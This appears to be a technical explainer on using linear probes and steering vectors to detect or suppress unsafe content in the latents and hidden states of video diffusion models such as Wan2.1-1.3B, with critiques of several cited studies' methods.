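# Testing with linear probes whether safety-relevant features are linearly accessible in the latent space of video diffusion models

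## How a video diffusion model works and where its representations can be read

A video diffusion model is a neural network that makes a video by starting from random noise and removing the noise a little at a time, usually to match a text prompt. It does this on a compressed array of numbers, the latent, and a separate network turns that array into pictures at the end. The question is whether someone can tell from the numbers inside the model that the video will be unsafe, using nothing cleverer than a weighted sum of those numbers. Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling The REINS*, reported that the answer depends on where one looks: a single direction separates safe from unsafe videos in the internal activations of the denoising network, and this does not hold in the latent. (REINS is the name of their method.)

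"The latent" can mean more than one thing, though, and the claim is hard to judge without knowing which is meant. Following one video through a model helps distinguish the meanings.

### One video, from prompt to pixels

One example is Wan2.1-1.3B, a text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run or alter it on their own machine. Kundu and colleagues used it to generate videos of 33 frames at 480 by 832 pixels, in 50 denoising steps.

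First, a text encoder, the language model umT5, turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors 512 tokens long (a token is roughly a piece of a word). Then the sampler, the loop that runs the generation, draws a block of random numbers in the shape of a compressed video, without using the prompt.

How the network gets from noise to a video follows from its training. According to the technical report *Wan* (2025), the developers compressed a real video into a latent x₁, drew noise x₀ of the same shape, and mixed the two:

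x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀, with t between 0 and 1

During training, the network received the mixture, the value of t and the text, and learned to predict the velocity, x₁ − x₀, by reducing the squared error of its prediction. To generate a video, the sampler starts at t = 0 with pure noise, gets a predicted velocity from the network, moves the latent a small step along it, and repeats. The latent contains very little video early on. At t = 0.1, the weights are nine parts noise to one part video.

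Kundu and colleagues describe a version in which the network predicts the noise itself and the mixing weights follow a different schedule. These differences matter little here. The two papers also use different notation, with x₀ standing for the noise in one and the clean latent in the other.

The network that makes these predictions is a transformer. It cuts the latent into small patches, each spanning one latent frame and a two-by-two square of positions, and turns each patch into a vector called a token. The tokens then pass through 30 blocks. In each block, self-attention mixes information between tokens from different places and moments in the video, cross-attention adds information from the text vectors, and a small feed-forward network processes the result. Each block also receives the step's value of t through a few scaling and shifting parameters. After the last block, a final layer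 projects the tokens back to the shape of the latent to give the predicted velocity.

Most of these models run the transformer twice per step. The technique is classifier-free guidance, and its purpose is to make the output follow the prompt more closely. One pass gets the prompt and the other gets an empty one, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

guided = unprompted + w·(prompted − unprompted)

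When w = 1, this is the prompted prediction. Kundu and colleagues set w to 5 for Wan2.1-1.3B, which gives five times the prompted prediction minus four times the unprompted one and so exaggerates the difference the prompt makes.

Each step produces two sets of activations, one from a pass with the prompt and one from a pass without it, and anyone who reads or alters activations has to account for both. After the first step, even the pass without the prompt carries some information about it, because earlier guided steps shaped the latent it works on. Wan's pipeline runs the passes separately, while the CogVideoX, LTX-Video, Mochi and Allegro pipelines put both into one batch. A change to the activations also has to go into both passes. The formula multiplies the prompted prediction by five and subtracts four times the unprompted one, so a shift that appears in both predictions keeps its original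 size, while a shift in only the prompted prediction becomes five times larger. This arithmetic is only approximate for changes to activations, because the blocks between the change and the prediction are nonlinear, but Kundu and colleagues found that altering one pass alone degraded the picture.

After the fiftieth step, the latent should contain no noise, and the decoder turns it into 33 frames. The decoder is one half of a video autoencoder. The other half, the encoder, compresses videos into latents for training and isn't used when generating video from text alone.

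### The three sites and their sizes

A probe can read a representation of the video at three sites. The *clean latent* is the compressed tensor that the encoder makes from a finished video, or that the sampler produces at its last step, before decoding. The *noisy latent* is the partly denoised tensor that the sampler updates at every step; Kundu and colleagues call it the noise-space latent. The *hidden states* are the token vectors that each transformer block outputs during a denoising step.

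Wan's autoencoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and time by a factor of 4, except that the first frame gets its own latent frame. It stores 16 numbers, or channels, at each position. *Latent Bridge* (2026), which uses the same autoencoder, reports the same figures. A clip of 33 frames at 480 × 832 pixels therefore becomes 1 + 32/4 = 9 latent frames of 60 × 104 positions. The patches halve height and width again, which leaves 9 × 30 × 52 = 14,040 tokens. The model card from Wan (2025) gives each token vector a width of 1,536. Kundu and colleagues mention widths of about 1,920 to 4,096 for their models, but those don't apply to this one.

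| Site | Shape for this video | Numbers | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean latent | 16 × 9 × 60 × 104 | 898,560 | Once, after the last step |
| Noisy latent | 16 × 9 × 60 × 104 | 898,560 | At each of 50 steps |
| Hidden states | 14,040 × 1,536 | 21,565,440 | At each of 30 blocks, in 50 steps, in 2 passes |

The raw video has 39.5 million numbers, so the latent is 44 times smaller. The hidden states at a single block and step are 24 times larger than the latent, and one video produces 3,000 such sets, or about 65 billion numbers. This is too much data to fit a classifier to directly, so researchers usually pool it by averaging over space, time or tokens. Kundu and colleagues average the hidden states over all 14,040 tokens, and then over the first half of the denoising steps, to get one vector per block for each video. This averaging removes information about where and when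 in the video anything happened.

The sites differ in size, but the more important difference is what information they contain at each denoising step. At the first step, the noisy latent is random noise drawn independently of the prompt, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, could recover the prompt from it. The hidden states at that step already contain information from the text, which enters through cross-attention. By the last step, the noisy latent has become the clean latent, which contains all the information the decoder uses to produce the video. A result about "the latent" early in denoising may therefore not hold late in denoising. The result Kundu and colleagues report is for the noisy latent during the first half of denoising.

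### What a linear probe reads

A probe, as Khatri and Prabhu (2026), in *Latent Space Probing for Adult Content Detection in Video Generative Models*, explain, is a lightweight model that someone trains on the frozen internal representations of a larger model, to test what information those representations encode. A *linear* probe is about the simplest version. It multiplies each coordinate of the representation z by a weight, adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold:

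score = w·z + b

The probe predicts "safe" if the score is above zero and "unsafe" otherwise. Training fits the weights w and the offset b to labelled examples and leaves the video model unchanged. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the probe scores each video by how far its representation lies along that direction.

Linear probes use only a weighted sum because a more powerful probe could compute the feature itself. A large enough network can detect violence from raw pixels, for example, so its success would not show that the pixels are organised by violence. A weighted sum can compute very little, so if it detects violence in videos it was not trained on, the representation must already encode the distinction in a simple form. This is roughly what "linearly accessible" means.

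The probe has to predict safety-relevant features, which are properties of a video that a safety policy covers. In practice, the list of features comes from benchmarks. For *SafeSora* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024), people labeled 57,333 generated videos with 12 tags, including explicit sexual content, violence and gore, child abuse, animal abuse, drugs and weapons, terrorism, and racial discrimination. *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset of more than two million real and generated videos in six unsafe categories, covering harms such as nudity, self-harm, incitement to violence and deepfakes.

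Kundu and colleagues used both benchmarks but gave each video a single binary label, which is "safe" if a safety classifier's score for the finished video passes a threshold. One direction must then capture kinds of unsafe content that look very different, such as a beheading and a racist caricature. Dai and colleagues found that no two of their 12 tags had a correlation as high as 0.5. If one direction does cover most of them, then either the model represents something like "objectionable" in general, or a few frequent and visually obvious categories account for most of the result.

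The SafeSora labels apply to the prompt and video together, because a clip can look harmless by itself and still be harmful as a response to its prompt. Hidden states contain traces of the prompt that may never appear on screen. Training probes directly on these labels would therefore favor hidden states in the comparison between sites, for reasons unrelated to how well they represent the video.

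### Why the latent may not sort videos by meaning

The training loss for Wan's autoencoder combines four penalties: one for pixel differences between the original and the reconstruction, a perceptual penalty that compares the two through the features of another vision network, a very light penalty that keeps the latent values close to a normal distribution, and, in the last stage, an adversarial penalty for output that a separate network can tell from real video. None of them refers to what the video is about, although the perceptual penalty uses a little knowledge of image content to judge whether the reconstruction looks right. Two clips of the same street, one with a stabbing and one with a handshake, may differ in only a small patch of pixels, and nothing in the training pushes their latents far apart or pushes the latents of all stabbings to the same side of a linear boundary.

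Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), who build these models, also argue in *VideoRAE* that training on pixel reconstruction biases the latent towards local appearance and leaves the generator to learn meaning by itself.

Linear-probe results on ordinary labels fit this. *Motion Beyond Pixels* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies on UCF101, a set of short clips showing 101 human actions. Probes reach 14.51% on clean latents from the CogVideoX autoencoder and 16.94% on those from Wan2.2, compared with 92.84% on features from DINOv3, a vision network that learns without labels and without having to reproduce pixels. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap for still images on ImageNet, with about 8% for the Stable Diffusion autoencoder and 84.5% for DINOv2.

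Compression alone does not seem to explain the difference in probe results. Zhao and colleagues also compressed the DINOv3 features into a small latent, and a linear probe on it still got 79.17%. For the same clip, that latent would hold only twice as many numbers as Wan2.1's. The two latents differ mainly in what their training had to preserve.

The latent may still be useful for safety. Accuracy of 14% to 17% on UCF101 is poor but well above the roughly 1% expected from guessing, and telling safe from unsafe is a coarser task than naming one of 101 actions. Some unsafe categories also have simple visual cues. Khatri and Prabhu point out that early detectors of adult images used skin-colour histograms and texture. A reconstruction latent keeps this kind of local appearance, so sexual content might well be linearly accessible in a latent where terrorism is not.

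The argument also applies to only one family of autoencoders. Xie and colleagues build their latent from the features of a frozen video-understanding network, and the V-RAE autoencoder that *Latent Bridge* uses does something similar with DINOv3. There is much less reason to expect these latents to lack semantic information.

Unlike a reconstruction autoencoder, the transformer has to turn text into a representation of a scene to predict well at high noise levels, because the text is then its best evidence about what the video should contain. This happens somewhere in its 30 blocks, so the hidden states are a sensible place to look for safety-relevant features, though this does not guarantee that the features are present or linearly accessible.

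### What a direction would be good for

One use of linear probes is to monitor videos as they are generated. The common defences are prompt filters, which can miss a harmful request once someone rewords it, and output filters, which can't act until the whole video exists. A linear probe on pooled hidden states takes 1,536 multiplications. If it works early in denoising, as Kundu and colleagues' account suggests, an operator could stop a bad generation before most of the 50 steps have run. Khatri and Prabhu instead read the clean latent of CogVideoX just before decoding. This adds 4 to 6 milliseconds, but stopping there saves only the decoder's work. Their classifiers are not linear, so their results leave open how well a linear probe would work.

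The more ambitious use is control. A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to a representation while the model runs, in the hope of changing the output. In the hidden states h this amounts to

h′ = h + λ·δ

where δ is the direction, the same for every token, and λ sets how hard to push. The model's weights don't change, and nobody has to list forbidden concepts in advance. The appeal is obvious for open-weight models, many of which come with no safeguards, although a user who controls the machine can also leave the vector out. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could even reverse it to make the output worse.

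A direction can predict a label well enough for monitoring and still fail for steering. Steering requires the rest of the model to respond sensibly when the direction is added, which may not happen if, for instance, the resulting activations or latents are unlike those produced in training. Kundu and colleagues' main evidence against the latent comes from steering. They added a direction to the noisy latent and got either no gain in safety or ruined video. This does not show whether a probe could have read safety from the noisy latent.

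## Deciding exactly what is being tested

Kundu and colleagues took their failed steering run as a sign that "safety is not linearly accessible in the noise-space latent", which is a claim about reading. When someone says that a model "encodes safety", they may mean any of four things:

| Claim | What it says | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The representation holds information about the label | Some predictor, however complex, beats chance on held-out videos |
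| Readable | A linear probe can extract that information | A weighted sum predicts the label on held-out videos, above controls |
| Used | The model relies on the information to produce its output | Removing it changes the output |
| Steerable | Adding a vector along it changes the output as intended | Steered videos become safer and are still decent videos |

If a label is readable or used, it must also be present. Few other implications hold between these properties. For example, a label can be present, readable and used without being steerable.

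### Why reading does not guarantee steering

A model can represent information in a form that no single vector captures. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that at the middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, a small nonlinear network scored above 0.7 on all five families of factual concepts, while the paper's linear measure was zero. Steering had no effect there and worked only in late layers, where the linear measure rose above zero. That measure depends on whether a concept aligns with the model's output matrix, so a newly trained linear probe could still succeed where the measure is zero.

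A probe can also detect a feature that the model doesn't use. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looks for directions that predict when a language model will give in and change its answer. In Qwen-1.5B, the direction scored 0.632, significantly better than with shuffled labels, yet removing it didn't change the model's behaviour. Removing a direction that scored 0.710 also had no effect, but removing one that scored 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. A probe that convincingly beats chance is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the detected feature.

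Something similar happens in video models. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, probed three of them on simulated clips of moving balls. In Wan 2.1, a probe on hidden states averaged over all tokens predicted a rolling ball's speed with an R² of 0.78. (R² is the share of the variation a prediction explains; 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.) But steering failed when they added the same vector to every token, which is how Kundu and colleagues steer for safety. Kneifl and colleagues could make left-rolling balls roll right only with a separate vector for each token.

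One reason for the gap is that the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction in which the feature varies. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n, where s is the safety signal and n is a fluctuation unrelated to safety. The best probe computes h₁ − h₂, which cancels the fluctuation, so its direction is (1, −1). Safe and unsafe videos differ on average only in h₁, so the difference-in-means direction is (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction would also shift h₂, which doesn't depend on s, and this might disrupt computation in the rest of the model.

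Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three language models with a family of directions that runs from one kind to the other:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how the representations vary within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much to ignore that variation. A small λ gives a direction that cancels fluctuations, like (1, −1) above, and a very large λ gives Δμ. They compared directions at steering strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that worked best for steering was closer to Δμ than the one that worked best for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

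Adding one vector to the latent may not change a feature, even one that the model certainly uses. The decoder produces the whole video from the clean latent, so it uses whatever in the latent encodes a visible knife. But adding the same 16 numbers at every position shifts the whole clip in the same way, and there is no reason to expect that to remove the knife. A feature may also occupy many directions at once. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) tried to change the direction of motion that a video encoder represents, and measured the error as the angle between a separate probe's reading and the target. Using about 20 probe directions at once reduced the error from 82.9 degrees to 11.9, but using one to five left it above 50.

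The depth at which probes read a feature best can differ from the depth at which interventions have the most effect. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) found that probes on Wan's 1.3B model read physical plausibility best at block 22 of 30. But when noise was added to one block at a time, blocks 0 to 8 had the largest effect on how plausible the probes rated the resulting video. This is a rough test of whether the model uses the feature in a given block, because the noise damages everything in the block and early damage passes through more of the network. Kundu and colleagues found a related mismatch for safety. Their separation score rises with depth, while steering works best about halfway through the network. In late blocks their safety rate reached 1.0, but only because generation collapsed and the ruined videos contained nothing unsafe, which is why the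 table includes the words "as intended".

### What the hidden states can add to the latent

If a probe succeeds on the hidden states and fails on the latent, that doesn't prove the transformer has information that the latent lacks. Esmati and colleagues draw this conclusion about plausibility. Their linear probes averaged 81.27% on Wan's hidden states and 50% (chance) on the clean latents, and they call the signal "absent" from the latent.

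Ghorbani (2026) points out in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* that this cannot be right if "information" has its usual technical meaning. The Shannon mutual information I(Y; Z) is how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about a label Y, for a predictor with unlimited computing power. No computation on Z can increase I(Y; Z), a theorem called the data-processing inequality.

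Researchers often probe a finished video by encoding it into a clean latent z, mixing in random noise ε, and running the transformer once with a prompt u. The hidden states h are then a function of z, u and ε, so

I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; z, u, ε) = I(Y; z, u)

The inequality is the theorem, and the equality holds because the noise is independent of the video, the prompt and the label, so it adds no information. Instead of adding random noise, Esmati and colleagues run a deterministic sampler backwards from the clean latent, but the same bound applies. If implausible videos can be identified from the resulting hidden states, the latent and prompt together must already have contained that information. Ghorbani could predict plausibility from Wan 2.1's clean latent after applying one fixed nonlinear transform.

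For a video that the model generates itself, the hidden states at each step are a function of the noisy latent x_t and the prompt u, so the bound becomes I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; x_t, u). If the sampler adds no fresh noise along the way, the starting noise and the prompt determine the finished video. All the information about whether the video will be safe is therefore present before the first denoising step, but the only obvious way to extract it is to run the model, so saying that information is present is a very weak claim.

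The bound covers the latent and the prompt together. Because the prompt enters the transformer separately, the hidden states can easily hold more information than the latent alone. A comparison between sites is fair if both probes receive the prompt, or if the model runs with an empty prompt, as Kneifl and colleagues did.

Pooling creates the other gap, because the bound applies to the whole latent rather than an average of it. Attention can move information between tokens before pooling, so the averaged hidden states may keep information that averaging the latent destroys. Ghorbani notes that a linear probe on a latent averaged over time cannot distinguish two clips whose latent frames are the same but in a different order. For Wan, averaging over all positions also leaves only 16 numbers from the latent, compared with 1,536 from a transformer block. A poor probe result on those 16 averages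 is very little evidence about the full latent, which has 898,560 numbers.

### Usable information

If Shannon information can't grow inside the transformer, a better measure has to take account of who is reading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose one. They start with a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f sees a representation Z and gives a probability to every possible label, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label Y. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average penalty that any member of the family can achieve:

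H_V(Y | Z) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[Z](Y)

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the predictors see nothing and have to give every video the same probabilities. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

Suppose half the videos are safe. A predictor with no input can do no better than give each label a probability of 50%, so its log loss is 1 bit per video (using logarithms to base 2). If the best linear probe always gives the right label a probability of 90%, its loss is about 0.15 bits per video, so the linearly usable information is about 0.85 bits per video.

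When V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon information, but when V is restricted, processing the data can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much Shannon information about its topic as the plain text because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. An ordinary reader learns almost nothing from the message until someone decrypts it. Similarly, a transformer that makes safety linearly readable may only be converting information already in the latent and prompt into a form that a linear probe can use.

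In these terms, "linearly accessible" means that I_V is above zero when V is the family of linear probes. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) stress in *Conditional probing* that choosing V is a hypothesis about how a representation encodes the label. If a linear probe fails, that is evidence against a linear encoding, but the representation may still encode the label in another form.

### A label that no linear probe can rank

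A toy example shows how badly a linear probe can fail. Suppose a latent contains only two values, a and b, such as the values at the same spot in two successive frames. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is whether they differ.

| a | b | Label | a + b | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | same | +2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | same | −2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | differ | 0 | 2 |
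| −1 | +1 | differ | 0 | 2 |

A common score for a probe is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. Any weighted sum of a and b gives opposite scores, p and −p, to the two "same" points and opposite scores, q and −q, to the two "differ" points. Of the four possible pairs, the "differ" point ranks higher in exactly two, whatever p and q are, so every linear direction has an AUC of 0.5. The difference in means gives no direction to use, because both classes average to (0, 0). The absolute difference between a and b separates the classes perfectly, with an AUC of 1.

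The latent contains 1 bit of Shannon information about the label, but none of it is linearly usable. The best logistic regression assigns each of the four points a probability of 50%. Taking the absolute difference makes the full bit linearly usable.

AUC is safer to report than accuracy, which can suggest a real signal even when the direction does not rank the classes at all. For example, a probe that predicts "same" whenever a + b is above 1 is 75% accurate, because it gets three of the four points right: (+1, +1) and both "differ" points. Accuracy also depends on how common each label is. Wan2.1-1.3B's safety rate on the SafeWatch prompts was 0.24 before steering, so labelling everything unsafe would be 76% accurate.

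No single steering vector can turn both "differ" points into "same" points. The vector would have to raise b by 2 relative to a for (+1, −1) but lower it by 2 for (−1, +1). This is true even if the model uses the absolute difference for everything it does.

### What a representation adds to a baseline

Because the hidden states also carry the prompt, a probe may score well on them just by reading the prompt. The usual remedy is to train a second probe on a baseline, here the prompt alone, and subtract its score. Hewitt and colleagues show how this can mislead. Suppose the probe on the prompt detects most of the unsafe videos, and the probe on the hidden states detects only those that came from harmless-looking prompts. The difference would be negative, even though the hidden states contain exactly the information that the prompt lacks.

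Their alternative, conditional probing, trains one probe on the baseline B and another on B together with the representation Z. The difference estimates

I_V(Z → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, Z)

which is what Z adds for someone who already has B. The choice can change a conclusion. In the language model ELMo, simple subtraction put the top layer 0.04 bits behind the layer below it on parts of speech. Conditioning on the input words cut the gap to 0.02 bits.

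Ghorbani applied the method to MDM, a diffusion model that generates human motion from text. A fifth of the way through denoising, a linear probe on the best layer predicted how well balanced the finished motion would be with an R² of 0.838. A linear probe on the model's running estimate of the finished motion reached only 0.723, so the layer seemed to contain information missing from the estimate. But after Ghorbani pooled more data, allowed nonlinear readouts and tuned them all equally, R² was 0.889 using the estimate and 0.863 using the layer. Using both also gave 0.889, so the layer added nothing. The exception was predicting how fast a jumping body falls, where adding a layer raised R² from 0.351 to 0.428.

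Video models also provide an estimate of the clean latent, which in Wan's notation is x_t + (1 − t)·v, where v is the predicted velocity. This estimate is worth probing separately because, early in denoising, it shows the coming video much more clearly than the noisy latent does.

### Stating the test

"Safety is linearly accessible in the latent" leaves most of the test open, and each omission can change the answer.

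The label has to be specific, because how well a probe separates safe from unsafe content can depend on the domain. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test on language models in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*. Despite the title, they fitted a separate direction for each domain. F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, were often above 0.90 on finance prompts but only in the mid-0.70s on social media. A probe may also learn something that merely accompanies the label. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which is about models that control robots, gives the example of a probe for the target object's position. If the target in training was always a red mug, the probe may simply track the mug, and changing the instruction to "pick up the blue bowl" would expose this. Similarly, a violence probe could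 track dark streets if most of the violent training videos were set there.

The step number alone doesn't determine the noise level. A fifth of the way through denoising, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.10 in MDM and 0.002 in MotionDiffuse, another model that Ghorbani tested. Pooling can matter even more. When Kneifl and colleagues probed Wan for the strength of gravity in a clip, they got an R² of 0.13 from an average over all tokens and 0.92 from the tokens around the moving object.

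The amount of training data can reverse a comparison. With 25 training prompts, balance computed directly from MDM's estimate scored 0.783 and a tuned readout of the layer scored 0.617, but with about 200 prompts the layer's readout was ahead, 0.863 to 0.784. The test also needs a control for what the prompt alone predicts and a check, such as a control task, on how well the probe can learn arbitrary labels.

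With example numbers filled in, a claim about the noisy latent could read:

> Wan2.1-1.3B generates 2,000 videos from 500 SafeSora prompts, and a named safety classifier labels each finished video safe or unsafe. At t = 0.5, where signal and noise have equal weight, we average the noisy latent within each cell of a 4 × 4 spatial grid and keep the nine latent frames separate, which gives 2,304 numbers per video. A logistic regression that uses these numbers and the prompt's text vector has a higher AUC on new videos from 100 unseen prompts than one that uses the text vector alone.

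Testing the other half of what Kundu and colleagues report means replacing the latent with the hidden states of a specified block, averaged over the same grid and frames, and keeping everything else the same. If they are right, the hidden states should give a clear gain in AUC and the latent little or none.

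## Collecting labelled videos and recording the representations

Training a probe requires a label for each video and the model's activations at the site the probe reads. It is hard to get both for the same video. People have labelled many finished videos, but the model under test didn't generate most of them, so there are no activations to go with the labels. Videos that the model does generate come with activations, but nobody has labelled them.

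### Human labels and classifier labels

Kundu and colleagues used the labels in SafeSora and in SafeWatch-Bench, the benchmark that comes with SafeWatch, to train two safety classifiers, one per dataset. They ran these classifiers on new videos that each model generated from the datasets' prompts, and did not probe the labelled videos themselves.

Each classifier passes eight evenly spaced frames through SigLIP, a frozen pretrained vision network. A four-layer transformer then combines the frames, averages over time and gives each class its own probability. There are 13 classes for SafeSora (the 12 harms plus "safe") and 7 for SafeWatch-Bench.

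The classifier uses eight frames per clip, about a quarter of a 33-frame Wan clip and a seventh of a 57-frame LTX-Video clip, so it could miss a brief event. It also isn't given the prompt, although SafeSora's annotators judged prompt and video together. Kundu and colleagues kept the training checkpoint that was most accurate on the test split, so accuracy on that split will overstate the classifier's accuracy on new videos.

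Random labelling errors lower a probe's score. Suppose half the videos are safe and the classifier mislabels 10% of each class at random. A probe that detected safety perfectly would get an AUC of only 0.90 against the classifier's labels, because it would rank 81% of pairs correctly, tie on 18% and get 1% wrong.

Systematic labelling errors are more dangerous than random ones because they can raise the probe's score. If the classifier tends to label dark clips safe, a probe can score higher by detecting brightness. Steering along the probe's direction would then darken the videos, and the same classifier would label more of them safe.

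Kundu and colleagues also score SafeSora videos with the classifier trained on SafeWatch-Bench, and SafeWatch-Bench videos with the classifier trained on SafeSora. They find the same pattern of improvement, so the result is unlikely to come from quirks in one dataset's labels. But both classifiers use SigLIP and the same eight-frame sampling, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. Human raters who don't know which videos were steered would be a stronger check. This is feasible because 500 evaluation prompts give only 1,000 short clips per model.

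The rarer class also needs enough videos. Kundu and colleagues find each direction from 500 videos, one per prompt, and evaluate it on 500 other prompts. Unsteered Wan2.1-1.3B has a safety rate of 0.52 on the SafeSora prompts, which suggests about 260 safe and 240 unsafe videos for finding the direction. For Wan2.2-TI2V-5B on SafeWatch-Bench, the rate is 0.03, which suggests only about 15 safe videos. An average over 15 videos gives an unreliable estimate of a direction in thousands of dimensions. It would be better to keep generating videos until both classes reach a minimum size, perhaps 200.

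### Three ways to record a representation

| Method | Videos and labels | Transformer passes per video | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the model's own sampling | New videos, which need labels | 100 (50 steps, 2 passes each) | The prompt influences everything |
| Add noise to an existing video | Any labelled video | 1 per noise level | The model might not have made this video from this state |
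| Run the sampler backwards | Any labelled video | About 100 | Approximation error |

**Recording the model's own sampling** is the most direct method. A hook, a small function attached to a transformer block, copies the block's output at chosen steps while the model generates as usual. Kundu and colleagues used this method, as did Ghorbani, who saved every layer of the motion model MDM at six points in each run. The recorded activations are the states that a monitor would read and a steering vector would change. The hook copies them before the video is finished, but the label describes the finished video, so the probe has to predict the outcome. Classifier-free guidance runs the model both with and without the prompt, so a study also has to choose which pass to record. Ghorbani recorded the pass with the prompt.

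Researchers can use existing labelled videos by adding noise to them. They encode each video, mix noise into its clean latent and run the transformer once. Kneifl and colleagues did this at six noise levels, with the signal ranging from a hundredth to about six times the strength of the noise. They left the prompt empty because a caption that didn't match the clip would have added a conflict of its own. Their models also received the clip's first frame as a clean image. In safety probing, that frame would often reveal the label, so a text-to-video model is the better choice.

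The inputs resemble those in training, but they don't come from a real generation run. At t = 0.1, the mixture is mostly noise, and a model that continued from there might produce a quite different video. The label describes the original video, so the probe tests whether the transformer's representations encode unsafe content from a noised video. This doesn't show whether the probe can detect unsafe content that the model is about to generate.

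**Running the sampler backwards** tries to find the path by which the model would have generated an existing video. Esmati and colleagues start from the clean latent and retrace the sampler's steps towards noise. A forward step of size h, using the Euler method, is

x_{t+h} = x_t + h·v(x_t, t)

where v is the velocity that the transformer predicts. Reversing it exactly means solving

x_t = x_{t+h} − h·v(x_t, t)

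but the unknown x_t is on both sides, and solving for it would take many transformer passes per step. Esmati and colleagues instead evaluate the velocity at the point they already have:

x_t ≈ x_{t+h} − h·v(x_{t+h}, t + h)

The error in one step is about −h²·(Dv/Dt), where Dv/Dt is the rate at which the velocity changes along the path. If the path is straight and the speed constant, there is no error. Over the whole run, they show that the error is at most about

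M·h·(e^L − 1)/L

where M is the largest size of Dv/Dt and L limits how strongly the velocity responds to a change in x. The bound is proportional to h, so doubling the number of steps halves it.

For example, if a single number x has velocity v = x and we go back from x = 1 in ten steps of 0.1, the exact reverse gives 0.386 and the approximation gives 0.349, an error of 0.037. With a hundred steps of 0.01, the error is 0.0037. For a real transformer, L is unknown and could be large, so the formula shows how the error shrinks but not whether a hundred steps are enough.

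Esmati and colleagues varied the number of steps on Wan's 1.3B model. Their probes classified physical plausibility with an accuracy of 0.82 at 100 steps but 0.57 at 20 steps. Even with 20 steps, sampling forwards from the recovered noise gave a recognisable copy of the original video. A good reconstruction therefore does not show that the recorded activations are usable.

Esmati and colleagues conclude that the signal is specific to the exact path, and they object to adding noise because it takes the state off that path. This conclusion seems too strong, since Kneifl and colleagues read speed and direction very well from states with added noise. A coarse reversal may do worse simply because its errors produce inputs that are neither on the path nor like the noisy latents used in training. The recovered path also differs from the usual generation path, because Esmati and colleagues set the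 guidance scale to 1, while Kundu and colleagues generate Wan videos at 5.

Recording representations while the model samples is the best default for a claim about safety during generation. Adding noise to labelled videos is a useful supplement because it takes little extra work and makes use of human labels. If the two methods give very different directions, that would be worth knowing before anyone tries to steer the model.

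### What else could separate the classes

A probe trained on the dataset of Khatri and Prabhu could succeed by detecting differences between the source websites rather than adult content. The dataset has 11,039 ten-second clips, of which 5,086 violate a policy on adult content and 5,953 don't. The violating clips come from 91 videos on adult websites and the others from 69 videos on YouTube.

The two sources probably differ in many ways besides nudity, such as compression, resolution, lighting, camera work and watermarks. A reconstruction autoencoder keeps much of this local appearance, so a classifier on the latent could learn to recognise the website. Khatri and Prabhu reduced the link between topic and label by taking YouTube videos from many categories, including cooking, sports and news, but every non-violating clip still comes from YouTube.

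Harmless clips from the adult videos would be a good control. They should exist, because annotators recorded when the explicit content started and ended in each file. If a classifier trained on the main dataset classifies these clips as violating, it is at least partly relying on features of the source. Re-encoding everything with the same settings would also help, although it can't remove artefacts already in the pictures.

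Each source video supplies 69 clips on average, and clips from the same video share people, rooms and lighting. A classifier trained on 55 of a video's clips could use these shared details to label the other 14 correctly without learning to detect adult content. Putting all clips from a source video into the same split prevents this, and Khatri and Prabhu say they did so.

The clip counts raise some doubt about whether each video's clips were kept in the same split. One class is divided into 4,762, 596 and 595 clips and the other into 4,068, 510 and 508, all within two clips of an 80/10/10 split. Splitting individual clips at random within each class would give these numbers. Whole videos of about 69 clips would rarely divide so evenly unless someone balanced them deliberately. If clips from the same video were in both the training and test sets, the best classifier's F1 score of 97.29% is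 weak evidence of how well it would do on new videos. Even if videos were kept whole, the 1,103 test clips would come from only about 16 videos, so the uncertainty would be much larger than the number of clips suggests.

The column totals also appear swapped. The clips listed as violating add up to 5,953 and the others to 5,086, the reverse of the printed totals. This may be only a typing error, but if it carried over into the scoring, the reported precision and recall would belong to the wrong class.

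It is also unclear how Khatri and Prabhu made the latents. One passage describes running the clips through the encoder and the diffusion model, and another describes using the encoder alone. Generated latents may differ from encoded ones, so the choice of method affects how well the classifier would work during generation, as they acknowledge.

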